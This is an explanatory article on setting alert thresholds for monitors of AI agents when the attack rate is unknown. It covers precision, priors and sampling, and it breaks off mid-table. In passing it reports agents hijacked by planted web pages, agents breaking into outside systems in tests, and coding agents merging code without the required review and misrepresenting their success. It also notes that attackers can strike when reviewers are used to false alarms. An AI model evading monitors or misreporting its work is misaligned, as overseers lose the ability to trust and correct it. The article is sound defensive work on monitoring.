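# Setting alert thresholds when the base rate of AI attacks is unknown

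## What an alert threshold does and why the attack rate matters

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to read files, run code, send email or open web pages. Organisations that run large numbers of agents cannot have people read everything the agents do, so many use a monitor, a second system that reads each agent's activity and gives it a suspicion score. The monitor raises an alert when a score reaches a chosen value, called the alert threshold, and people review only the activity that triggers an alert.

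The monitor looks for attacks, meaning any harmful action by an AI agent that its operator did not authorise, whether it comes from the agent's own aims or from instructions that an outsider planted, say in a web page the agent opened. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, use a fairly typical design. A language model rates points in the record of an agent's work from 1 to 10 for suspicion, and a score at or above the threshold sends the case for review. They let the operator adjust the threshold according to how many false positives its reviewers can handle.

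A lower alert threshold catches more attacks but wastes more of the reviewers' time. The right threshold depends heavily on how common attacks are. If they are rare, a monitor with excellent test results can still produce alerts that are almost all false.

### Two error rates and the curve that joins them

Two numbers describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold. The detection rate (true positive rate, or TPR) is the share of attacks that raise an alert. The false alarm rate (false positive rate, or FPR) is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alert. A session is one run of an agent on one task. Testers usually estimate the detection rate by staging attacks and the false alarm rate by running the monitor over work they believe to be harmless.

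Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, or at best leaves one of them unchanged. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest produces the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It starts at the corner where nothing raises an alert and ends at the corner where everything does. A monitor that assigned scores at random would trace the straight diagonal between those corners, and a useful monitor's curve bows above it. The curve shows which combinations of the two rates a monitor can achieve, but not which combination to choose.

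The attack rate doesn't appear on this curve, because each of the two rates is calculated from only one kind of session. Adding a million harmless sessions to the test set, for example, doesn't change the detection rate. Testers can therefore fill half a test set with attacks and still measure both rates properly. But the person who reads the alerts wants to know what share of them is real, which is called the precision.

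Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected definitions of "false alarm rate" from papers on intrusion detection and found several that conflict. The most common one, which is also the one used here, divides the number of false alarms by the number of harmless events. Another divides it by the number of alerts, which gives one minus the precision. When attacks are rare, the same monitor can have a false alarm rate of 1% under the first definition and more than 99% under the second.

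### From the two rates to precision

The base rate, written p, is the share of sessions that contain an attack. Take N sessions. Of these, pN contain an attack, and the monitor raises an alert on p·TPR·N of them. The other (1−p)N are harmless, and they produce (1−p)·FPR·N false alerts. Precision is the real alerts divided by all alerts, and N cancels:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to an alert. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) uses the same formula for monitors of AI agents. The formula assumes that TPR and FPR stay the same when p changes. That holds if attacks become rarer but both attacks and harmless work otherwise look the same.

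An equivalent form is easier to do in one's head. Divide the real alerts by the false ones and the formula becomes

real alerts : false alerts = [p / (1−p)] × [TPR / FPR]

The odds that an alert marks a real attack equal the odds of an attack before the alert, which depend on how often attacks occur, multiplied by the monitor's detection rate divided by its false alarm rate. If a monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 80. On a test set that is half attacks, the starting odds are 1 to 1, so the odds after an alert are 80 to 1 and precision is 98.8%. If one session in 100,000 contains an attack, the odds after an alert from the same monitor at the same threshold are about 80 to 100,000, a precision of 0.08%.

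A precision figure from a test set means little without the share of attacks in that set. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of whether language models acting as judges can detect hidden intentions in other models, high precision was an artefact of high prevalence (the base rate). With GPT-4.1 as the judge, precision had collapsed by the time prevalence was down to 5%. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common summary of precision and detection rate, because, as they put it, misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark built to study it.

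Plain accuracy, the share of all sessions the monitor classifies correctly, is an even worse measure. If one in 100,000 sessions is an attack, a monitor that never raises an alert is 99.999% accurate.

### Axelsson's calculation

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before there were AI agents to monitor. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson analyzed it for intrusion detection systems, which scan a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is judging what a positive test result means without considering how common the condition is.

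He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It writes about 1,000,000 audit records a day, each logging one event such as the opening of a file. He supposed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. That makes 20 suspicious records in a million, so p = 2×10⁻⁵.

Now give this installation a perfect detection rate. With a false alarm rate of 10⁻⁵, one in 100,000, the formula yields

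2×10⁻⁵ / (2×10⁻⁵ + 0.99998×10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.67

so about two thirds of the alarms are real. One can check this by counting. If every ten records form one event, there are 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. The detector raises two real alarms and, on average, one false one.

Axelsson then varied the inputs. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to a more believable 70% reduces precision only modestly, from about 66% to 58%, even though the detector now misses nearly a third of intrusions. Raising the false alarm rate to 10⁻³ reduces precision to about 2%, because there are now a hundred false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Yet a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would look very good in most test reports. When attacks are rare, precision therefore depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's usefulness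 more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

Axelsson thought that if half of all alarms were false, that would already be too many for most human operators. His evidence came from control rooms in power stations and factories, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. He acknowledged that his figure of two intrusions a day was also a guess, called his probabilities subjective, and left measuring them to future work. His calculation shows how severe the requirement is for a given p, but it doesn't help find p.

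Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2006), give a more extreme example in which p = 10⁻⁵, detection is perfect and the false alarm rate is 1%, so only one alarm in a thousand is real. They also warn against simply maximising precision, because it reaches its maximum as the false alarm rate goes to zero, even if the detection rate also goes to zero. A monitor that raises a single correct alert in a year has 100% precision, however many other attacks it missed.

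Looking at the sessions with no alert does not help much either. When p is 10⁻⁵, at least 99.999% of them are harmless for any monitor that does better than chance. The percentage is this high because almost all sessions were harmless to begin with, and a useless monitor would produce nearly the same figure.

### What counts as one case

A false alarm rate is always measured per unit of something, such as a network packet, an audit record, a message, a step of an agent's work, or a session. Axelsson called the choice of unit the "unit of analysis problem" and admitted that he had somewhat skirted it by treating every ten records as one unit.

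The choice matters a lot for agents, because a session can contain hundreds of steps and many monitors score each step separately. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that Abbasi and colleagues tested, checks whether each action serves a goal the user did not set. Its standard rule flags the whole session if any step looks wrong. The monitors of Pramod and colleagues likewise flag a session at the first message that reaches the threshold.

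Suppose such a monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step. A harmless session of 100 steps avoids an alert only if none of its steps triggers one. If false alarms on different steps are independent, the chance of that is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the monitor flags about 9.5% of harmless 100-step sessions. At 1,000 steps, it flags about 63%. To flag only 0.1% of harmless 100-step sessions, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

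Treating steps as independent is a simplification, because steps in one session share a task and a set of tools. A monitor that wrongly flags one step will probably flag its neighbours too, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer sessions. For sessions of 100 steps, the true share of sessions with a false alarm must lie between 0.1%, if every step in the affected sessions raises one, and 10%, if no session has more than one. The per-step rate alone can't narrow this hundredfold range, so the session-level rate has to be measured on whole sessions.

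The other quantities change with the unit as well. An attack that takes several steps gives the monitor several chances to notice it, which raises the detection rate per session. The base rate is lower per step than per session. If sessions have 100 steps each, and one session in 100,000 contains an attack that takes up a single step, then one step in ten million is an attack. The formula works with either unit as long as all three numbers refer to the same one. Combining a per-step false alarm rate with a per-session base rate makes a monitor look far better than it is.

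Erbacher calculated how many false alarms can result when the unit of detection is as small as a packet. His example is a network that receives 2.5 terabytes of traffic a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. The detector raises false alarms on 0.37% of packets, a typical rate for published detectors that do not rely on known attack signatures. That produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled twelve alerts an hour, reviewing them would take about 37,000 analysts working at once. Counting by session makes the problem less severe, as he notes, but does not remove it.

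### Why nobody knows the base rate for AI agents

The formula requires a value for p, but there is no trustworthy one for AI agents. Abbasi and colleagues say only that successful hijacks are likely to be "a small and unknown share" of an organisation's sessions.

The attack rate is hard to estimate partly because confirmed cases are so few. If an operator found two attacks last month and knew it had missed none, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying monthly rate would still run from about 0.24 to 7.2, a factor of thirty. The choice of denominator can matter even more. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006, in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The later *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts seven such runs after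 a search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. The first gives a rate of about 4×10⁻⁵ and the second about 1.5×10⁻⁸, nearly 3,000 times lower, and neither is the rate for another company's agents doing office work.

Some attacks also go undetected. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that held the seventh run, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the time of its first report had noticed nothing. An operator can try to correct for misses by dividing the number of confirmed attacks by the detection rate. But that rate comes from staged attacks, so the correction works only if real attacks are about as easy to spot, and the ones that stay hidden are presumably harder.

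Counting alerts is no substitute for knowing the attack rate. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% raises about 10,000 false alerts on a million harmless sessions a month, and chance moves that total by around 100 each month. If ten more sessions contain attacks and the monitor catches eight, the total rises by eight. That increase would be too small to detect in the monthly count even if the false alarm rate were known exactly, which it never is.

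The base rate also depends on what one counts. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of "monitor evasion", such as merging code without the required review, in about 2% of them, and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about another 2%. Each rate is about a thousand times the one in Axelsson's example, in part because the study counts misbehaviour much more ordinary than a break-in. The rates also depend on who was using the agents. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agent could break. The study also found lies of omission hard to catch, because a judge has to check the entire record for something missing.

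Even a good estimate of the attack rate would become outdated. Operators replace their models every few months and give them new tools and kinds of work, and each change can alter how often an agent does harm. Cárdenas and colleagues described a similar problem in intrusion detection, where the likelihood of an attack might not be known in advance and can change while the system is running.

The last difficulty is that attackers can choose when to strike, which diseases cannot do in medical screening, the source of most textbook examples of base rates. Someone who plants instructions in a popular web page can leave the page harmless for months and then hijack every agent that opens it on one afternoon, so that p is near zero in all the historical data and then jumps. An agent with aims of its own might likewise wait for an opportunity. Axelsson mentions old advice among security people, with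 a source from 1948, that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm during normal operating hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. If an intruder follows this advice, the attack rate depends on the alarms, and an estimate of p from quiet months would miss that dependence.

### An example with three thresholds

In a hypothetical deployment, an operator runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a month with one monitor. Testers have measured the monitor's performance at three thresholds. A is the lowest and most sensitive, B is in between, and C is the highest and most selective. All three are points on the same ROC curve, with true and false positive rates counted per session. A false alert counts as a loss of 1 unit, representing the reviewer's time, and a missed attack counts as a loss of 10,000 units. A caught attack counts as no loss, a simplification that assumes the alert comes in time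 to prevent the harm.

Suppose for the moment that p = 10⁻⁵, so that ten sessions a month contain an attack. The counts are averages.

| Threshold | Detection rate (TPR) | False alarm rate (FPR) | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.5 | about 50,000 | 0.019% (1 in 5,300) |
| B | 0.80 | 0.01 | 8 | 2 | about 10,000 | 0.080% (1 in 1,250) |
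| C | 0.60 | 0.001 | 6 | 4 | about 1,000 | 0.60% (1 in 170) |

All three look respectable in a test report. In use, even C, the most selective and by far the most precise, sends reviewers about 170 alerts for each real attack. It also misses four in ten attacks, at a loss of 10,000 units each.

Moving the threshold from C to B catches two more attacks a month and adds about 9,000 false alerts. Moving it from B to A catches another one and a half and adds 40,000. If p were 10⁻⁴, the same two moves would catch 20 and 15 more attacks, but they would add almost the same number of false alerts because nearly all sessions would still be harmless. For a given threshold, the cost of false alerts is almost fixed, while the cost of missed attacks grows in proportion to p. If the operator knew p, it could add the two costs and choose the threshold with the lowest total. It knows the cost of each kind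 of error and has measured both error rates, but it doesn't know whether attacks occur in zero, ten or a thousand sessions a month.

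## Choosing a threshold with a prior over the attack rate

An operator that does not know p can still calculate the expected loss from each threshold at any given value of p. It can then describe its uncertainty with a prior, a probability distribution over p held before seeing the data, and choose the threshold with the lowest average loss over that distribution.

### Expected cost and the slope rule

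Write c_FA for the cost of a false alert and c_miss for the cost of a missed attack. A session is harmless with probability 1−p, and it then causes a false alert with probability FPR. It contains an attack with probability p, and the monitor then misses the attack with probability 1−TPR. So

expected cost per session = (1−p)·FPR·c_FA + p·(1−TPR)·c_miss

Cárdenas and colleagues use a slightly more general version, in which a caught attack can also cause a loss. Only the differences between losses affect the choice of threshold, so c_miss should be the extra loss from missing an attack instead of catching it. If an attack usually does half its damage before anyone reads the alert, an attack that would do 10,000 units of damage if missed has a c_miss of 5,000.

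If the operator lowers the threshold a little, the extra false alerts cost (1−p)·ΔFPR·c_FA per session, where Δ stands for the increase in a rate, and the extra catches save p·ΔTPR·c_miss. The change pays for itself if

ΔTPR / ΔFPR > ((1−p)/p) × (c_FA/c_miss)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. A typical curve is steep at high thresholds and flattens as the threshold falls, so the operator should lower the threshold until the slope equals the right side.

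With only three thresholds, we can compare the slopes between them. In the running example c_FA is 1 and c_miss is 10,000, so at p = 10⁻⁵ the right side is about 10, and lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if the slope is above that. Moving from C to B raises the detection rate by 0.20 and the false alarm rate by 0.009, a slope of about 22, so this move is worthwhile. Moving from B to A raises them by 0.15 and 0.04, a slope of only 3.75, which is too low.

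*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) gives an equivalent rule, which is to raise an alert whenever the probability of an attack, given everything the monitor observed, exceeds c_FA/(c_FA + c_miss). Here that cutoff is one in 10,001, because a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a false alert. About one in 4,500 of the extra alerts at B compared with C is an attack, which is above the cutoff, but the rate falls to about one in 27,000 for the extra alerts at A. B can therefore be the right choice even though only one in 1,250 of its alerts is real.

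The same comparison at other attack rates shows that C is best when p is below about 4.5×10⁻⁶, A when p is above about 2.7×10⁻⁵, and B in between. These are the average costs per million sessions, or one month:

| Attack rate p | Attacks a month | Cost with A | Cost with B | Cost with C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 50,500 | 12,000 | 5,000 | C |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 55,000 | 30,000 | 41,000 | B |
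| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 100,000 | 210,000 | 401,000 | A |

The two boundaries are only a factor of six apart. If the operator can only estimate the rate as between four and thirty attacks a month, any of the three thresholds could be the right one. An estimate based on one or two confirmed attacks would have a much wider range.

At extreme attack rates, none of the three is best. Below about 1.7×10⁻⁷, or one attack every six months, even C's thousand false alerts a month cost more than it saves by catching attacks, and the operator would do better to ignore the monitor. Above about 1.9×10⁻³, the operator should have people review every session. Cárdenas and colleagues found the same at low attack rates with a detector from a 1998 intrusion detection evaluation. As p fell, the best operating point moved down the ROC curve towards the corner with no alerts, and only a very high cost for missed attacks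 could justify running the detector. They give the example of a government network that cannot tolerate undetected intrusions and has enough staff to sort through the false alarms.

The attack rate and the costs enter the rule only as a product, so uncertainty about the costs matters as much as uncertainty about the rate. At p = 10⁻⁵, B is the best threshold if a missed attack costs between about 4,500 and 27,000 units. Few operators could state the cost of a missed attack that precisely. An operator that widens its definition of an attack to include ordinary misbehaviour raises p but lowers the average c_miss, so it has to change both numbers.

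### Why the mean of the prior decides

The expected cost can be rearranged as

FPR·c_FA + p·[(1−TPR)·c_miss − FPR·c_FA]

For a given threshold, everything here except p is constant, so the cost is a straight line in p, and its average over the prior equals its value at the prior's mean. For a single choice of threshold, the operator can therefore replace the whole prior with its mean and use the boundaries above.

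Suppose the operator thinks p lies somewhere between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ and has no idea where. One way to express this is a log-uniform prior, which gives each factor of ten the same probability. Its mean is

(10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶) / ln(100) ≈ 2.15×10⁻⁵

This falls between the boundaries, so B has the lowest average cost, at about 53,000 units a month compared with 61,000 for A and 87,000 for C. But under the operator's prior there is only a 39% chance that B has the lowest cost at the true p, and the rest of the probability is split almost evenly between A and C.

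The mean is also about twice the prior's median of 10⁻⁵, which most people would probably give as their best guess. The gap grows with a wider prior. A log-uniform prior from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ has the same median, which would suggest B, but its mean is about 1.1×10⁻⁴, so A is best.

The best choice depends heavily on the prior's upper limit and hardly on its lower limit, because high values of p contribute most of the mean. In the original prior, values above 5×10⁻⁵ have only 15% of the probability but contribute half of the mean. With an upper limit of 10⁻⁵, the mean is 3.9×10⁻⁶ and C is best, while with an upper limit of 10⁻³, the mean is 1.4×10⁻⁴ and A is best. A becomes better than B once the upper limit passes about 1.3×10⁻⁴, only 30% above the original value. Reducing the lower limit a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹, gives a mean of 8.7×10⁻⁶, and B is still best.

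A small chance of a much higher attack rate has the same effect. If the operator keeps the original prior but assigns a little over half a percent of the probability to an attack rate of one in a thousand, A becomes the best threshold. Disagreement about which prior to use is therefore mostly disagreement about how high the attack rate could plausibly be, and this is where the operator has the least evidence. Near the point where the best threshold changes, choosing the wrong one of the two neighbouring thresholds adds little to the expected cost. Using A instead of B under the original prior adds about 15%.

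### When the spread of the prior matters

Using only the prior's mean works for a single decision with additive losses. It stops working when the operator can learn about p and change the threshold later. An operator that knew p exactly and always chose the threshold with the lowest expected loss would lose about 39,000 units a month, averaged over the log-uniform prior, instead of 53,000. Information about p is thus worth up to 14,000 units a month. If the operator were already certain that p was 2.15×10⁻⁵, it would still choose B, but information about p would be worth nothing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) draws this distinction for medical tests. The mean is the right number for interpreting one patient's result, but deciding whether to run more trials requires the full distribution.

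Attacks that arrive together are another complication, because the average rate doesn't account for clustering. Imagine that there are normally no attacks, but about once in a hundred months a planted web page hijacks a thousand sessions in an afternoon. The average rate is 10⁻⁵, which points to B. But once reviewers confirm one hijacking, they can search for the others and block the page. C would catch about 600 of the thousand, and the first alert might come within minutes, so the extra alerts from B would add very little. However, a thousand simultaneous hijackings might do much more than a thousand times the damage of one, such as by overwhelming the people who have to repair it, which would be a reason to set a lower threshold.

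Risk aversion also matters. An operator that could not survive a monthly loss of 200,000 units might prefer A to B, because if p were 10⁻⁴, it would lose an average of 210,000 a month under B. Like an insurance premium, this choice would cost it about 8,000 units a month on average. Taken to the extreme, this reasoning leads to a minimax threshold, which ignores the prior's probabilities and uses only its range.

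### What a run of clean reviews shows

The obvious way to improve a prior over the attack rate p is to have people carefully read randomly chosen sessions. If sessions are independent, the probability of finding no attacks in n of them is (1−p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding none therefore puts the 95% upper bound on p at about 3/n, a formula known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for any n above 30, as a reminder to surgeons who had begun to report operations with zero mortality.

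To rule out an attack rate above 4.5×10⁻⁶, and so be confident that C is best, the operator would need about 670,000 reviews that find no attack. At twelve reviews an hour, the pace Erbacher assumed for security analysts, that is a year's work for about 28 people. This figure assumes that reviewers never miss an attack. If they catch only 60%, they find attacks at a rate of 0.6p, and the number of reviews needed rises to 1.1 million, more than the operator's monthly traffic. Ruling out A takes about 112,000 reviews, again assuming that reviewers miss nothing.

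Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar limit by asking how far a clean result should shift belief between a harm rate of p and a rate half as high. If p is one in a thousand, a clean result on 520 test prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is close to no evidence. Even 100,000 clean trials can halve those odds only if p is above about 1.4×10⁻⁵. A single failure is far more informative at such low rates. With 520 prompts and p = 10⁻⁵, it provides more than 250 times as much evidence, in bits, as a clean result. Kaur also points out that a harm rate measured by red-teamers depends on how they provoke and score the harm as well as on the model, so an operator can't use it as a base rate for ordinary office work.

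All these numbers depend on sessions being roughly independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives bounds on the risk from AI agents after tests with no failures, warns that its assumptions can fail when attempts share a hidden cause. A planted web page is one such cause. If nobody had activated the page during the month that reviewers sampled, the 670,000 clean sessions would amount to a single observation that the page was dormant that month.

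A Bayesian operator would update a prior over the attack rate instead of computing an upper bound. The usual prior is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has mean a/(a+b) and is roughly equivalent to having already seen a+b sessions, of which a were attacks. After r attacks in n reviewed sessions, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(a+r, b+n−r), with mean (a+r)/(a+b+n). If r = 0 and n is much larger than a+b, the mean is close to a/n, so it depends directly on the operator's choice of a.

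The standard priors for expressing ignorance disagree here about which threshold is best. After 100,000 clean reviews, the uniform prior Beta(1, 1) gives a mean of 10⁻⁵ and the Jeffreys prior Beta(½, ½) gives 5×10⁻⁶. B is best under both, though only narrowly under the Jeffreys prior. Kerman's *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (2011) proposes Beta(⅓, ⅓) as a better default, which gives 3.3×10⁻⁶ and makes C best. More clean reviews would not bring the priors into agreement, because the three means stay in the same ratio however large n is. Kerman notes that the prior's influence is most conspicuous when events are rare.

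Winkler and colleagues conclude that one should use a prior based on existing knowledge rather than one that assumes ignorance. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known rate of 0.15% for the old agent. With a prior that had a mean of 0.15% and gave a 95% chance that the rate was below 0.75%, the upper bound after the same 167 patients was 0.11%. This advice is harder to follow for AI agents because they have no predecessor with a well-measured attack rate.

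They also warn against using a cautious upper bound in a calculation that needs a mean. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The calculated chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% with the rule-of-three bound as the test's false positive rate and 5.3% with the posterior mean, so the cautious bound made the disorder look less likely. An operator that used 3/n for p after 100,000 clean reviews would get 3×10⁻⁵ and choose A, while the posterior means above would lead it to choose B or C.

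Under the log-uniform prior from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, the mean drops from 2.15×10⁻⁵ to about 5.0×10⁻⁶ after 100,000 perfect reviews with no attacks. After about 118,000 such reviews, the mean crosses the boundary and C becomes best. If the 100,000 reviews found one or two attacks, B would remain best, and if they found three, A would be best. So an operator willing to act on its prior needs less than a fifth of the reviews required to meet the 95% standard. But if each review costs as much as a false alert, it would take more than eight months to recover the cost of 118,000 reviews, and p may well have changed by then.

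### Estimating the attack rate from the alert rate

The monitor has already scored every session, so it is tempting to get p from the alerts instead. The share of sessions that raise an alert is p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR. Solving for p gives

p = (alert rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect tests. It works well when the condition is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate the share of add-on skills for AI agents with security vulnerabilities. The classifier flagged 26.1% of skills, and correcting for its errors raised the figure only to 26.5%.

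When attacks are rare, the estimate depends on a small difference between the alert rate and the false alarm rate. At threshold B with p = 10⁻⁵, the alert rate is 0.010008, and attacks account for only 0.000008 of it. Suppose testers measured the false alarm rate as 0.0095 when it is really 0.0100. The formula then gives p ≈ 6.4×10⁻⁴, which is 64 times too high and would lead the operator to choose A. If they measured 0.0105, the formula would give a negative attack rate. An error of 0.0005 is typical of a test on 40,000 harmless sessions. To reduce the typical error in p to the size of p itself, the testers would need about 160 million sessions known to be harmless.

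The variance formula shows the problem in general. In the version that Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use at the image-sharing site Pinterest, it is

Var(p) ≈ [Var(alert rate) + p²·Var(TPR) + (1−p)²·Var(FPR)] / (TPR − FPR)²

When p is tiny, uncertainty about the detection rate adds almost nothing to this because it is multiplied by p², while uncertainty about the false alarm rate counts in full. Dobi and colleagues therefore spend most of their checking effort on items that are truly harmless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the denominator can also make the correction unstable when the detection rate is not much higher than the false alarm rate.

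This has gone wrong in practice. In an early survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, the test's false positive rate was somewhere between 0.2% and 1.2%. Although that range is narrow, one reanalysis cited in *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* put the share of people with antibodies anywhere from 0% to 2.1%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, complain that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is often negative and that its usual confidence intervals treat the test's error rates as known exactly. For AI agents, *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of customer conversations in which a language model acting as judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With an alert rate of zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula can only give zero or less.

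Better statistical methods offer limited help. Some estimate the attack rate from the whole distribution of suspicion scores instead of a single cutoff. In simulations reported in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2019), maximum likelihood was among the methods with the shortest confidence intervals, and Rogan–Gladen-type corrections had the longest. But Tasche tested rates of 5% and 20%, thousands of times higher than those at issue here. All such methods also assume, as the precision formula does, that only the proportion of sessions that are attacks changes, which is false if attackers learn to look harmless.

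Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which takes the monitor's alert rate and subtracts the monitor's average error on a random sample that people have labelled. They prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance. For the running example, with people labelling 100,000 of the million sessions, the paper's formulas give a typical error in p of about 3×10⁻⁴, compared with 4×10⁻⁴ for Rogan–Gladen. But counting the attacks in the labelled sample and ignoring the monitor would give a typical error of 10⁻⁵. False alarms make the monitor's alert rate so noisy that adding it to the human labels makes the typical error about thirty times larger. A refined version of the method gives the alert rate a weight chosen to minimise the error, and in this example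 the best weight is close to zero.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. About one report in a thousand was a real case, and according to the study, the corrected count becomes meaningless at that rate. It therefore applied the correction only to reports that an initial filter had picked out, 78% of which were real cases. An operator can similarly have people check every alert to learn how many attacks the monitor caught. The operator would still have to estimate how many attacks occurred in sessions with no alert.

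### Random review of unflagged sessions

The only direct way to estimate how many attacks the monitor missed is to have people read a random sample of the sessions that raised no alert. If a session had probability π of being chosen, any attack found in it counts as 1/π attacks, to account for the sessions nobody read. The estimate of the attack rate p is the number of attacks confirmed among the alerts plus this weighted count of missed attacks, divided by the total number of sessions. It is correct on average whatever the monitor's error rates are, as long as the reviewers are right and every session had some chance of being chosen.

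Estimating missed attacks from a random sample can be correct on average but of little use in a given month. With threshold B and p = 10⁻⁵, about 990,000 sessions raise no alert, and two of them contain attacks. If reviewers read 10,000 of these sessions at random, they have about a 2% chance of finding either attack. In a typical month they find nothing, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, or about 300 missed attacks. In the rare month when they find one, the estimate is 99 missed attacks.

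The operator can improve on this by sampling suspicious sessions more heavily. About 40,000 of the unflagged sessions score between thresholds A and B, and on average they contain 1.5 of the two missed attacks. If reviewers read 8,000 of those and 2,000 of the other 950,000, they can expect to find 0.3 attacks a month instead of 0.02. Each attack found in the suspicious group counts as five and each one found in the rest counts as 475, so the estimate is still correct on average.

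Dobi and colleagues have run a system like this at Pinterest every day for more than a year to estimate what share of the content users see breaks the site's rules. The system is more likely to sample items with higher risk scores, and a language model labels the sample. At the same labelling budget, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation with a violation rate of 0.5%, using the scores made the confidence interval 46% narrower. When they made the scores less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

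Sampling can favour high scores too strongly. When Dobi and colleagues made selection depend very steeply on the score, 20% of their sample were violations, but the interval was almost three times as wide as under the moderate scheme because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the result. This is a problem for agent monitoring because a new kind of attack that the monitor doesn't detect would score low. Only the 2,000 reviews of the least suspicious sessions could reveal it, and they probably won't if it is rare.

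Reviewers' false alarms also matter, even when they are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true rate of one in a thousand, labelling one harmless item in a thousand as a violation makes about half of the apparent violations false. At p = 10⁻⁵, one such error in 100,000 has the same effect. Before accepting an unusual result, Pinterest sends experts the items that affect it most. An agent operator would have so few apparent attacks in a month's sample that it could send experts all of them.

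### Showing the choice over a range of attack rates

Because these methods provide so little information about a rare p, it makes sense to show decision-makers the whole range instead of a single answer, for example with cost curves. Each threshold's expected cost is a straight line in p, so all the thresholds fit on one plot. The threshold with the lowest line at a given p is the best one there, and the best threshold changes where the lowest lines cross. In the running example, C is lowest on the left, B in the middle and A on the right, and anyone can overlay their own guess about p.

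Drummond and Holte developed the method, which Holte describes in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised* (2006). They put the costs and the attack rate together on the horizontal axis, using

x = p·c_miss / (p·c_miss + (1−p)·c_FA)

which runs from 0 to 1. A threshold's cost, suitably scaled, is then the straight line from FPR at x = 0 to 1−TPR at x = 1. In the example p = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to x ≈ 0.09, and B is best from about 0.04 to 0.21. A colleague who thinks a missed attack costs half as much can read the same plot at a different x. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains how this relates to the ROC curve. Every point on the ROC curve becomes a line on the cost plot, and the lower edge of all the lines shows the best achievable cost. A threshold whose line never touches that edge is not worth using at any attack rate. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*,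 by Provost and Fawcett (2000), deals with the same problem on the ROC plot itself. Holte adds that one can compute confidence intervals for the difference between two lines, which would show the range of x over which one threshold is reliably cheaper than another.

Cost curves require a figure for the costs, at least as a ratio. Cárdenas and colleagues proposed a plot that doesn't. It has precision on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical, with a separate curve for each attack rate, and they drew curves for values of p from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁶. They argued that people find it hard to judge whether a false alarm rate of 0.001 is much better than one of 0.005, whereas the share of alerts that are real means something to the person reading them. For the three thresholds, the precision at each attack rate is:

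| Threshold | Detection rate | Precision at p = 10⁻⁶ | Precision at p = 10⁻⁵ | Precision at p = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.0019% | 0.019% | 0.19% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.0080% | 0.080% | 0.79% |
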